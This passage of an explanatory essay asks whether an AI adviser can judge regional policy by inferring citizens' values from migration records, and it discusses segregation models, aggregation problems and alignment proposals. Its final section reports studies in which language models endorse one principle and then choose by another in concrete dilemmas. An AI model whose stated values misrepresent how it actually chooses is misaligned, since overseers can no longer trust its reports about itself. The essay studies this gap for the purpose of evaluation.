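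Some attempts to change people's values are legitimate. A campaign explaining the effects of inequality or a university course in ethics may lead some people to choose differently. Baum argues that distinguishing good influence from bad requires a separate ethical standard. Society's combined values can't supply that standard, because the influence changes them.

### When advice changes the evidence

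An adviser can also distort its own evidence without anyone intending it. Suppose 1,000 households move each year within a region. Half prefer town A, which is unequal, and half prefer town B, which is equal, but A has 600 free homes and B only 400. The adviser infers from the 600 moves to A that most people prefer it. On that advice, the ministry builds 100 more homes a year in A and 100 fewer in B.

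| Year | Free homes in A | Free homes in B | Households that prefer B | Moves to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 500 | 200 |

By the third year, the adviser has what looks like strong evidence that people are turning away from equality, although nobody has changed their mind. If B had started with more homes, the same process would have produced evidence of growing support for equality. A choice model that includes rent will detect part of the shortage if rents in B can rise, but not if the towns control rents and use waiting lists.

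The supply of homes affects people's actual moves. Builders in the United States completed 608,000 flats in multifamily buildings in 2024, the most since 1986, and tenants moved into about 550,000 flats that year, according to The MortgagePoint. Hayward, Martínez and Spell (2026), in *Jobs, Warm Weather and Retirement Destinations Contribute to Domestic Migration Patterns*, also expect housing development to influence which American counties attract people in future.

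The ministry can limit the problem by recording who applied for a home in each town as well as who got one. In the example, 500 applications for B would show a preference that isn't visible in the 200 moves, unless people stopped applying because they expected to fail. The ministry could also assign some homes or moving grants by lottery, as Bergman and colleagues did with their help for families. Comparing winners and losers would show how much of the change in moves came from the policy.

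### Moving and voting

A ballot on the two regional plans would avoid several of these difficulties. A family that can't afford to move would have as many votes as one that moves every year, and the household with $200,000 would have no more than its neighbours. Voters would also be answering the ministry's question, which is about the whole region rather than where they would like to live. The ballot would not settle whether a majority's preference makes the adviser's answer correct.

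Ballots leave people out as well. Children and later generations can't vote, many foreign residents may not, and some citizens stay at home. Voters can also misstate their preferences for tactical reasons, for example by abandoning a favourite that has no chance. And majorities can contradict themselves when there are three options, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose the ministry adds the option of leaving things as they are, and voters fall into three equal groups:

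| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth | Levelling | No change |
| 2 | Levelling | No change | Growth |
| 3 | No change | Growth | Levelling |

Two-thirds prefer growth to levelling, two-thirds prefer levelling to no change, and two-thirds prefer no change to growth. If the ministry holds two votes in a row, whoever sets their order can choose which option wins.

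Records of moves contain some information that a ballot doesn't. They can show what people gave up. A mover who accepts $2,000 less pay has given up that money for the whole package of features in the new town, while a voter can support equality at no immediate cost. The records also include foreign residents who have no vote, and they accumulate every day across hundreds of towns, whereas a ballot offers a few options every few years. People who leave a town have usually lived there, so they know more about it than someone voting on a plan.

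Moves can also help the ministry predict what happens after a vote. In the four-household town, equality wins by three to one, but the rich household may leave. If it does, the other three will have identical incomes and a Gini coefficient of zero, but the town will have lost 77 per cent of its taxable income. Records of how similar households responded to earlier reforms could help the ministry estimate that risk before the vote.

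## Whether a shared preference makes an output correct

Suppose the ministry's adviser has good records, a sound model of how people choose and a fair rule for weighting them, and it finds that citizens would give up 700 a year for one Gini point less inequality. The two regional plans would tie if that figure were 500, so the levelling plan fits citizens' values better than the growth plan. More records of moves wouldn't settle whether that makes it the better plan.

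### What the adviser could claim

The adviser could put its finding in three ways, which need different support.

| Output | What it needs besides accurate records |
|---|---|
| "Citizens act as if they value equality" | A model that gives equality a positive weight predicts their moves |
| "Citizens value equality" | Equality itself influenced the moves, and people chose well enough for their choices to express their values |
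| "The more equal plan is better" | Citizens value equality by more than the plan costs, and what they value determines, or reliably indicates, which plan is better |

When towns with good schools also have equal incomes, families who move for the schools act as if they valued equality. That description is accurate and would help the ministry forecast arrivals, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that these families value equality. Even if they do, we still don't know how much. Someone who would give up 100 a year per Gini point values equality and should still prefer the growth plan.

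To call the levelling plan better is to do more than describe citizens. An official could agree that citizens value equality and still think that the state shouldn't pursue it, or that growth would do more for their grandchildren. She might be wrong without having misread the data. To answer her, the adviser needs a reason why citizens' values should determine which plan is better.

Suppose citizens change their minds, and the number who prefer the levelling plan falls from 700 to 300 next year, although nothing else about the region has changed. If the plan was better because citizens preferred it, it is no longer better. If their preference was only evidence that it was better, the plan may be as good as before, and citizens may have become worse judges of it.

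### Why citizens' values might settle it

One defence comes from welfare economics. If a good life means getting what you prefer, a plan that gives citizens more of what they prefer is better for them, and nobody has to consult a separate theory of the good. This view also protects people from officials who think they know best.

People have preferences about things that never affect their lives. In an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, you meet a stranger on a train, hope that she recovers from an illness, and never hear of her again. If she recovers, your preference is satisfied, but your own life is hardly better. A citizen who wants smaller income gaps because she thinks large ones are unjust is in a similar position. She isn't reporting a benefit to herself, and she might support the levelling plan even if it cost her money.

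A defender can reply by counting only preferences about a person's own life. This would include a preference for living among people with similar incomes but exclude the citizen's objection to injustice, which is probably the attitude the ministry had in mind when it asked about equality.

Another defence is that the adviser should answer to the public, because it belongs to a public body and its advice affects everybody in the region.

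Majorities have often supported discrimination, however, and Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out in *Position* that a legitimate procedure can still produce a bad norm. A further difficulty with inference from conduct is that a family that moves house has authorized nothing, and may never learn that its new address counted in favour of a tax. A voter, by contrast, knows that she is voting, hears arguments and can campaign for the other side. The defender's best reply is the narrower claim that the adviser reports what citizens value, elected ministers decide, and "correct" means only that the report is accurate enough to guide them. That is a reasonable job for an adviser, but the defender has then given up the claim that the levelling plan is better.

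One can also treat citizens as witnesses. Thousands of families who have lived in different towns may know things about equality that no designer does, for example whether neighbours help each other more where incomes are similar. Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form in the same 1785 work that contains his voting paradox. Suppose each of n people, with n an odd number, independently has a probability p of being right about a yes-or-no question. The probability that the majority is right is

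P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. When each person is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 people about 99.9 per cent. The formula works just as well in reverse. If each person is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority of 1,001 is almost certainly wrong.

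People who read the same newspapers and talk to the same estate agents also share their errors, so a thousand of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent people. Living in a town teaches people what it is like, but not how much a region owes its poorer half. A defender can accept this and use people's moves only as evidence about the effects of equality, such as whether the levelling plan would make the region a pleasanter place to live. The adviser would still need to judge how much those effects matter.

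### Preferences that call for caution

Even people who accept one of these defences usually want to correct or exclude some preferences.

The easiest case is a shared preference based on ignorance. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which people in rich countries underestimated how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimated extreme poverty. A citizen who wrongly believes her region is already as equal as Norway may see no need for the levelling plan. An interviewer could give her the facts and ask again, but this corrects only the beliefs someone thought to check.

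Malice is harder to deal with, because better information may not change it. Suppose the ministry can give a grant worth 10 to either Ann or Ben. Carol gets nothing either way, but she would give up 3 to keep the grant from Ben because she dislikes his religion. If the ministry adds up preferences, Ann wins by 13 to 10 because of Carol's dislike. In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving out "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get.

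A preference for equality can also come from ill will. The ministry could reduce inequality just by cutting the richer half's incomes. A citizen who would pay for that may think large fortunes corrupt politics, or she may just enjoy seeing the rich lose. Her changes of address could look exactly like those of someone who wants the poor to have more.

Adaptive preferences are hard to detect because people hold them sincerely. Amartya Sen observed that people who have known only hardship may learn to want little, so satisfying their wants is a poor measure of how well they are doing. Kazeev and Phan describe something similar in countries where personal connections decide who gets a job. In the World Values Survey, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs this way, and fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work is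 never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard these attitudes as rational responses to bad institutions. An AI system that learned from how people behave there might infer that they prefer favours to rules, and its advice would then help keep the institutions as they are.

In the ministry's region, a cleaner who has never known a smaller income gap might give up only 200 a year to lower the Gini index by one point. After five years in a more equal region, she might give up 800. The later figure may be no more reliable, because people adapt to good conditions as well as bad ones. Someone who grew up in the equal region might take its equality for granted and also give up only 200. To decide which figure is distorted, the analyst needs a view about what people are entitled to expect, which is close to what the analyst hoped to learn from their preferences.

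### The same method applied to race

The method that might reveal a wish for equal incomes can also reveal a wish for neighbours of one's own race. Even apart from moral questions, it is hard to tell what people want from where they move, as the American economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971.

Schelling placed members of two groups at random on a board with some empty squares. Each was content as long as some minimum share of the immediate neighbours, such as a third or a half, belonged to the same group. Anyone below that minimum moved to an acceptable empty square. Every move changed the mix for both the old and new neighbours, which led more of them to move. The two groups ended up far more separated than anybody's minimum required.

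In another version of the model, people respond to the mix of a whole neighbourhood. Suppose Ash Street and Birch Street each have five blue and five green households. On each street, one household of each colour will stay as long as its own colour, counting itself, makes up at least 10 per cent of the street. The other four of that colour need at least 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. Everyone is content. Then the most tolerant blue household on Ash Street swaps homes with the most tolerant green household on Birch Street, because both have found new jobs.

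| What happens | Blue households on Ash Street | Minimum of the blue household that now wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 5 of 10 | Nobody wants to leave |
| The households with a 10 per cent minimum swap, for work | 4 of 10 | 50 per cent |
| Those with a 50 per cent minimum swap | 3 of 10 | 40 per cent |
| Those with a 40 per cent minimum swap | 2 of 10 | 30 per cent |
| Those with a 30 per cent minimum swap | 1 of 10 | 20 per cent |
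| Those with a 20 per cent minimum swap | 0 of 10 | No blue household is left |

The same thing happens to the green households on Birch Street, and the colours end up completely separate although nobody asked for more than half. If the two households with a 50 per cent minimum had swapped for work instead, everybody else would have stayed, leaving four households of one colour and six of the other on each street. So the same preferences can produce mixed streets or total separation, depending on who moves first.

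All ten moves, including the two for work, took a household to a street with more households of its own colour. The households behaved as if they wanted separation, and a planner who acted on that apparent wish would give them something none had sought.

Real preferences may be stronger than those in the example. Davis, Gregory and Hartley (2023), in *Preferences over the Racial Composition of Neighborhoods*, used credit records to track where people lived in 197 American metropolitan areas between 1999 and 2019, and estimated a choice model for 54 types of household. They used terrain to separate the appeal of a neighbourhood's racial composition from its other attractions. In American cities, affluent and white households are more likely to live on hills, and poorer, Black and Hispanic households on flat land. A flat neighbourhood should therefore have a larger Black share in a metropolitan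 area with many Black residents than in one with few. They compared neighbourhoods with similar terrain in different metropolitan areas, assuming that people had not chosen their area for unmeasured attractions of its hills or flat land.

On average, Black and Hispanic households preferred neighbourhoods with more people of their own group, and white households preferred fewer Black and Hispanic neighbours. When a neighbourhood's Black share was 10 percentage points higher, older white homeowners with good credit were about a third less likely to choose it. Adjusting for neighbours' incomes hardly changed the estimates. But young white renters with poor credit tended to prefer a larger Black share. Credit records don't list race, so the researchers inferred it from the block where each household first appeared. They calculated that this makes the preference for one's own race look weaker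 than it is.

They then simulated a policy that should have mixed neighbourhoods slightly. It expanded existing subsidized housing by 10 per cent and filled the new homes with tenants who had poor credit, in the same racial proportions as such households across the metropolitan area. In the model, other households' reactions more than reversed the mixing. The researchers measured segregation with an index that runs from 0, when every neighbourhood has the same racial mix, to 100, when the two groups share no neighbourhood. In Springfield, Illinois, the index for Black and white households rose from 31 to 91. When the researchers cut the racial preferences to an eighth of their estimated strength, the index did not change. Segregation between Black and white Americans has declined since 1970, which suggests that the model exaggerates how unstable today's neighbourhoods are.

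Bayer and McMillan estimated the same preference in dollars for the San Francisco Bay Area in 1990. Black households would pay $98 a month more than white households would for a neighbourhood with 10 per cent more Black and fewer white residents. They note that this gap may partly reflect shops, restaurants and other amenities that one group values more.

This evidence is at least as good as any the adviser has for equality. If citizens' revealed values were enough to make a plan better, a plan to segregate the races could be better wherever its supporters outnumbered or outbid everyone else.

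### What could justify treating the findings differently

The ministry presumably wants to act on the finding about equality but not the one about race, and it needs a reason for this other than liking one conclusion more.

One could argue that the racial preferences are unreliable. Some Black families may choose mostly Black neighbourhoods because they expect hostility elsewhere, which would make their preference adaptive. Some white families may have false beliefs about crime. These doubts are serious, but an analyst can raise similar ones about people who seem to want equality. Nor would these doubts justify rejecting a preference for separation that turned out to be informed and sincere.

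Dworkin's proposal would exclude a white family's wish not to have Black neighbours, because that wish concerns other people. It would also exclude much of the wish for equality, because a preference about the Gini coefficient is mostly a preference about other people's incomes.

Or the ministry could treat where people choose to live as a private matter that gives no guidance on public policy. A family may want neighbours who speak its language without wanting the state to sort people by origin. But the finding about equality also comes from where people choose to live, so the ministry would have to set it aside as well.

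A principle of equal standing does distinguish racial separation from the levelling plan. A public body that separates people by race marks some citizens as unfit to live beside others, and has often left them with worse schools and fewer jobs. The levelling plan raises incomes in both halves of the region and marks nobody as inferior. A ministry could therefore refuse any plan that denies some citizens equal standing, however many people want it.

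That is a good reason, but the ministry didn't learn it from the population register. It needs that principle to overrule what it learned there. A defender of the method might look for the principle in other conduct, such as votes for laws against discrimination. But if a majority had voted for segregation, the same search would produce the opposite principle.

### Other standards for the answer

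The adviser could ask what citizens would prefer if they were informed and reasoned well. A white family that avoids a neighbourhood because it overestimates the crime there would then change its mind. A family that knows all the facts and still dislikes people of another race might not, because facts and good logic don't by themselves change what a person cares about. Relying on these idealized preferences would probably weaken the case for separation without removing it. Nobody can observe them, so an analyst has to predict them, and she may predict that well-informed people would agree with her.

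In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version of this standard, "coherent extrapolated volition", under which AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. Kazeev and Phan object that the standard still depends on what people want. The system would tell some well-meant lies if idealized humanity approved of them.

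*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system follow norms suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate. The norms for a ministry's adviser might require it to show how each plan affects each group, to state its assumptions, and never to recommend a plan because residents dislike people of a particular race. These norms would govern how it advises but would not determine which regional plan is better.

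Kazeev and Phan worry that negotiators with bad values would write those values into the norms. Giving everyone affected a veto would help, since the people segregation excludes could block it. But people who want to discriminate could veto a ban on discrimination, so the negotiators need a prior view of which objections are reasonable.

Kazeev and Phan instead propose a minimum set of principles that preferences can't override. A system should solve the user's actual problem competently while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it should adapt to people's values. On legitimate disagreements, such as growth versus conservation, they want a system to present the range of reasonable views and not impose a single answer. Growth versus equality seems to be the same kind of disagreement. If so, the adviser could tell the ministry which plan fits citizens' values but couldn't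 call either plan correct.

Kazeev and Phan also say that these commitments keep a system from endorsing caste segregation, but it isn't clear how. They use "the rule of law" to mean chiefly that rules apply predictably and impersonally. South Africa's Group Areas Act of 1950 assigned racial groups to separate areas by published law, and an adviser could have helped to administer it accurately, competently and honestly. Kazeev and Phan could reply that a law which sorts people by race isn't impersonal, but that reply relies on a view about equal standing. They don't require a system to carry out every lawful request, and they leave room for separate limits on harmful outputs, but those limits would have to include the principle that rules out segregation.

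Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining everybody's moral views only moves the moral judgement to a less visible place. If the ministry combined citizens' moral views, including their views on segregation, to avoid choosing a principle itself, somebody would still have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. (Kevin Baum, the first author, is not the Baum who wrote about social choice ethics in 2020.)

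Their main example is a platform that must decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect her dignity. If the platform permits only options with at least two points in their favour, it may leave the photograph up but may not remove it. If a single point against an option forbids it, the platform may do neither. The considerations are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the choice of rule, which someone has to justify.

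Before the ministry adds up anyone's preferences, it has to decide whether to include a plan to separate the races among the options. A strong enough preference for the plan can win if it is included, and leaving it out is already a moral judgement. Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions belong to individuals and shouldn't be settled by adding up everyone's preferences. Someone who objects to nudity, for instance, may want her own phone to block it, whatever other users think.

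### How the adviser could word its answer

The adviser can still say a good deal, provided that its wording matches its evidence.

| What the adviser knows | What it could say |
|---|---|
| A model that includes equality predicts some groups' moves, but other explanations remain | "Some groups have tended to move to more equal places. We can't yet say why." |
| Several methods with different weaknesses agree that equality itself matters, but not on how much | "Residents seem to value smaller income gaps. We don't know whether they value them enough to justify the levelling plan." |
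| Moves, surveys and secret ballots all put the value clearly above 500 a year per Gini point | "Residents would give up more for equality than the levelling plan costs. If the ministry wants to follow their values, that plan fits them better." |
| The ministry has also adopted a public standard for judging plans, and the levelling plan meets it | "By the standard that the ministry has adopted, the levelling plan is better." |

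The evidence from migration and house prices is mixed, so the adviser could give only the most cautious of these answers. Better evidence would let it say more about residents, but it still couldn't say that the levelling plan is unconditionally better. Some officials will find the conditions tiresome, but an official who disagrees needs them to tell whether to dispute the data or the principle.

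The adviser should also report the finding about race. It could say that many households choose neighbourhoods with more people of their own race, so a scheme to mix neighbourhoods may lead some of them to leave. A ministry that wants integration needs this forecast and can use it without making separation a goal.

### When models state one value and choose by another

A ministry that gives its adviser a principle also has to check that the adviser applies it, because language models can endorse one principle and choose by another. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then posed similar choices in concrete situations. The share of answers that followed a given principle changed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and about 36 for Google's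 Gemini 2.0 Flash. The changes were smaller on equality and fairness, at 20 and 25 points. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. For example, one general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, which a model can answer without stating any value of its own.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between the values AI models state and the values they favor in specific dilemmas depends heavily on how researchers ask. It compared how 24 models ranked 16 values with the values they favored in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions about values and the researchers excluded those answers. When models could also decline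 to take sides in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to about zero or below, because few clear choices remained. Reminding the models of their own rankings did not reliably bring their choices into line.

Asking the adviser whether it values equality is therefore a weak test. The ministry could instead ask it to choose between regional plans in dozens of pairs, and let it answer that a choice depends on the ministry's priorities. The ministry could then check whether the adviser's recommendations change at the trade-off between income and equality that the ministry has set.
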